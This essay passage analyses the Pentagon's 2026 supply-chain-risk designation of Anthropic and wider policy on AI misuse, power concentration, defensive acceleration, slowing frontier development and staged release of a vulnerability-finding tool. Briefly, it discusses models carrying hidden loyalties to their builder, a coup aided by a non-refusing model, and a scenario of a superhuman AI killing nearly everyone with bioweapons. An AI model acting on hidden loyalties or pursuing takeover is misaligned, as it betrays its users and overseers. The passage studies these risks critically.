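Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February, and Amodei rejected it two days later. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two laws.

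| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the government, by two votes to one, on 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic's control over Claude could disrupt military work |
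| Effect | Struck down this designation | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim." She found no good basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

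The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

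The judges and Forethought both worry that a model's builder might control what it does for somebody else. Forethought's concern is hidden loyalties, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because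 since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon moved classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of that work had moved to other companies' models. Users of one major system had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok, and he claimed they liked ChatGPT better than Claude, though he had an obvious reason to say so. Replacing Claude evidently took months rather than years, and the military kept using it in the meantime, including, CNBC reported, in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

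Anthropic survived its refusal. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived, and its managers would know that when deciding whether to refuse.

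A supplier can refuse to take part if it accepts the consequences, but Anthropic could not stop the state from getting a similar capability elsewhere. Its position was closer to General Xu's than to that of the special forces in Moscow. Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts. If each of the four suppliers had an even chance of refusing a demand, independently of the others, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four would refuse. The chance would be even lower if the others had just seen the government punish the first supplier to refuse.

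Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model and now wanted several. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, to protect against coups. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control an army through a hidden loyalty, but easier for the government to replace a company that openly refuses.

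## Spreading a capability, restricting it or slowing it

Most proposals for handling a dangerous technology involve a trade-off like the one in buying military AI from several suppliers. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that people use "AI misuse" for two different dangers. One is that weak actors gain destructive power they never had. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried hard to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, and a good enough AI adviser might have helped it succeed. The other is that people who are already strong gain far more power over everyone else, for example when a president uses AI to overthrow his country's constitution.

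Weak actors become a serious danger only when a technology is offence-dominant, meaning attacking with it is cheaper or easier than defending against it. If AI helped health services stop an epidemic as much as it helped a cult start one, the spread of AI would be much less alarming.

The usual safeguards protect mainly against weak actors. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data, and protect its weights from theft. These measures don't stop a chief executive or government entitled to use the model. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power as separate ways for AI to go badly, and notes that many companies' safety policies cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Refusals may help a little against insiders, because an executive planning a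 coup would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the company could make that version hard to obtain.

Reducing the risk that small groups misuse a capability can increase the risk that the powerful use it to dominate others, and vice versa. If a developer gives a model that can design diseases to only twenty vetted organisations, a cult cannot use it, but those organisations gain an ability nobody else can match. Publishing the model's weights would end their advantage but also let the cult use the model.

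### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that in 1933 Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, had discovered that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it put out of work would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that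 a bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

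He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this destructive minority. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If police everywhere stopped 99% of them, at least 80 would still get through, and if nuclear bombs were easy to make, each could destroy a city.

Bostrom concludes that governments would need to watch everyone. In his illustration, each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He calculates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since one that refused could shelter attackers. He suggests that after losing a few cities, people might even support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would be 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

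People who cannot take off the tag, move to a country without it or plot in private against the officials who run it are dominated in the sense used here, even if those officials are kind. Bostrom acknowledges much of this danger, writing that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Some rulers want their subjects to be weak, which is a problem for the argument, sometimes made by defenders of central control, that AI could make its owners so rich that a few altruists among them could keep everyone comfortable at trivial cost. Nuclear weapons protect North Korea's rulers from foreign attack, for example, but North Koreans have no comparable protection from their rulers.

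Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The strength of the case for central control depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Narrower measures would also help against some threats. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that fewer people owned the machines that make it. The image of drawing inventions from an urn can mislead, because it suggests that people have no influence over which invention comes next.

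### Defence before attack

Governments and investors have some influence over which technologies advance fastest, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants them to use it. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), whose title stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, provided they do not require people to hand more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other, because small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, but when it is hard people either fight until the strongest rules or accept a permanent protector.

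The argument is most persuasive for disease, where a defence such as an air filter can do little harm if misused. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin suggests that better ventilation and air filtering could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, rapid tests that let infected people know to stay at home by a factor of three, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. These measures would reduce that number to about 0.8, so outbreaks would die out. The figures are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone has the filters and acts on the tests.

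Buterin also gives a reason to let AI itself spread. He argues that defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. For example, a person facing an extremely persuasive AI would be much safer with a slightly weaker one working for them. But he still thinks it would be good to slow superintelligent AI, and he does not favour advancing the frontier just because the resulting models are open.

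Buterin's optimism also depends on conditions that may not hold. Local authorities must control their own security, the leading AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once, and it must not control what everyone reads and hears. A government that bought all its protection from one company would not meet the first condition. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he has since urged every serious project to have a "decentralization model" as well as a business model, so that power does not build up inside the project.

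Few technologies are as purely defensive as a filter. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of pattern-recognition software, which can detect a cyberattack or help an attacker avoid detection, depending on how people develop, deploy and control it. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* expresses doubt that spreading defensive technologies would do much to stop great powers from using dangerous ones. It recommends more effort on institutions that maintain alliances and investigate threats.

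The attacker can also choose where to attack. If there are ten ways to cause a catastrophe, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding a good defence against each, the chance that they find all ten is only about 35%. Even very successful defensive research would probably leave a gap, and someone would have to restrict the capabilities that could exploit it.

### A head start for defenders

Restrictions on AI may not last, because the cost of matching an earlier model keeps falling. If a model costs $1 billion to train and that cost falls by two-thirds every year, training an equivalent will cost about $37 million after three years and $1.4 million after six. The agency enforcing the restrictions would then have to watch thousands of companies instead of a handful.

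Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks that permanently stopping a capability from spreading is the wrong aim. She calls the time between its first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use that time to prepare. Some buffer exists anyway because other developers need time to catch up. A developer can make better use of it by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

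Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, argue that restrictions are worthwhile only when the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the restriction can be targeted so that it does not prevent more good uses than bad ones. Sometimes the best target is something other than the AI. Controls on chemical weapons, for example, focus more on limiting access to the ingredients than on hiding information about which chemicals are toxic.

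The main objection is that someone has to choose who gets early access. If a private company chooses, it decides whose computers deserve protection, and voters cannot remove it. Those with access may also find reasons to prolong the restriction. They may exempt themselves from it, as the governments that signed the Brussels Act exempted their own troops.

Shared oversight would reduce the danger that whoever controls access to a capability abuses that position. Suppose access requires the agreement of the developer, a government agency and an independent body, and each has a 20% chance of acting corruptly. If they act independently, which they may not if the government appoints the independent body, the chance that all three are corrupt is less than 1%. However, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 49%, and any one of them could block access for selfish reasons. It would help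 if the restriction ended after six months unless all three voted to renew it, because no single body could then keep others out beyond that point.

### Slowing the leaders

A few months may not be enough to build good defences. Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling came from people who expect very capable AI within a few years and conclude that slowing dangerous development is also necessary. He would begin by making people legally liable for the harm AI does. This would include the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into, giving them good reason to secure it.

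If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, approved them every week. The approval would cover all of these chips or none, so no government could keep its own running while stopping everyone else's.

Calls to slow down became more prominent in 2026. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

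Slower progress would give legislators and defenders more time and could also reduce the leader's advantage. If followers are four months behind, slowing progress so that capability doubles every eight months instead of every four would cut that advantage from a factor of 2 to 1.4.

The effect of a complete pause depends on who pauses. If a leader with a four-month lead stops alone for four months, its followers catch up, so it will be reluctant to do so. If everyone stops for a year, the followers need sixteen months to match what the leader already has. Suppose the leader needs ten months to turn its model into control over other people. The pause would let it finish six months before the followers catch up, whereas without the pause they would catch up first. A pause in training is therefore safe only if someone also restrains the use of models that already exist.

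Cutting computing power raises a similar problem. After a 99% cut, a company that had 100,000 chips would have 1,000 and one that had 10,000 would have 100, so the first would still have ten times as many. Buterin's plan would spare consumer hardware, which would help small users a little. Governments would also want to exempt their armed forces. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of catastrophe and thinks exempting them might increase the risk.

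When the head of a leading company asks the whole industry to slow down, people have reason to be suspicious, since his company would start the slowdown near the front. Outside evaluators would partly address this suspicion if they could see what the company did with its unreleased models and were free to report it. They would be much less useful if they could test only whether a model was dangerous when customers used it.

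### A tool that finds software flaws

A tool that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in and help developers fix the flaws. Buterin expects attackers to find many flaws if they alone have such a tool. But if everyone has it, he expects developers to find nearly all the flaws in critical software before they release it. Anderljung and Hazell likewise think defenders could eventually become invulnerable, assuming that flawless code is possible. Buterin admits that most security experts are less hopeful. Even if he is right, the transition is dangerous because old software has to be repaired first.

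Imagine 1,000 organisations whose software contains one serious flaw each. Large software makers supply 800 of them and small makers supply 200. A maker that has the tool needs one month to write a fix. After that, half of the organisations that still lack the fix install it every two months. If only the large makers get early access and attackers get the tool after *T* months, where *T* is at least 1, the number of organisations they can still attack is

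N(T) = 800 · 2^(−(T − 1)/2) + 200.

The figure falls from 1,000 after one month to 600 after three, 300 after seven and about 213 after thirteen. The first few months of delay help most, but a delay of any length does nothing for the small makers' customers.

The developer cannot simply choose thirteen months, because AISI found that open models were only four to seven months behind in hacking. The table assumes that a rival publishes an equivalent tool after four months, or after seven if a pause delays it.

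| Policy | Who has the tool first? | Who can write fixes early? | Who can attack early? | Organisations still open when everyone has the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Everyone | All makers | Anyone | 1,000 |
| Early access for large makers | The developer and large makers | Large makers | The developer and large makers | 483 |
| Early access for all makers | The developer and all makers | All makers | The developer and all makers | 354 |
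| Early access for large makers, with fixes installed twice as fast | The developer and large makers | Large makers | The developer and large makers | 300 |
| Early access for large makers, with a three-month pause | The developer and large makers | Large makers | The developer and large makers, for three months longer | 300 |

Publishing the tool at once lets small makers start working on fixes immediately. By the seventh month, 125 organisations would remain open to attack, compared with 300 if only the large makers had the tool. But anyone could attack during the first month, before any fix was ready. Giving every maker early access avoids much of this trade-off but makes a leak more likely. If each maker has a 1% chance of leaking the tool, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten makers and 40% with fifty.

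Installing fixes twice as fast protects as many organisations as the three-month pause, without giving the holders three more months in which only they can attack. In this example, spending on automatic updates and engineers for hospitals and town councils is better than a longer restriction. A pause would be more useful where defenders could not work faster, for instance if they had to replace hardware.

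These figures hold only if whoever has the tool reports what it finds. If a spy agency has it and tells nobody, all 1,000 organisations stay vulnerable however long the delay lasts. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company, which issued a fix in March 2017. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code. In May the WannaCry attack used that code to disable more than 200,000 computers around the world whose owners had not installed the fix, many of them in British hospitals. Because the agency had kept the flaw secret, the hospitals had only had two months to protect themselves.
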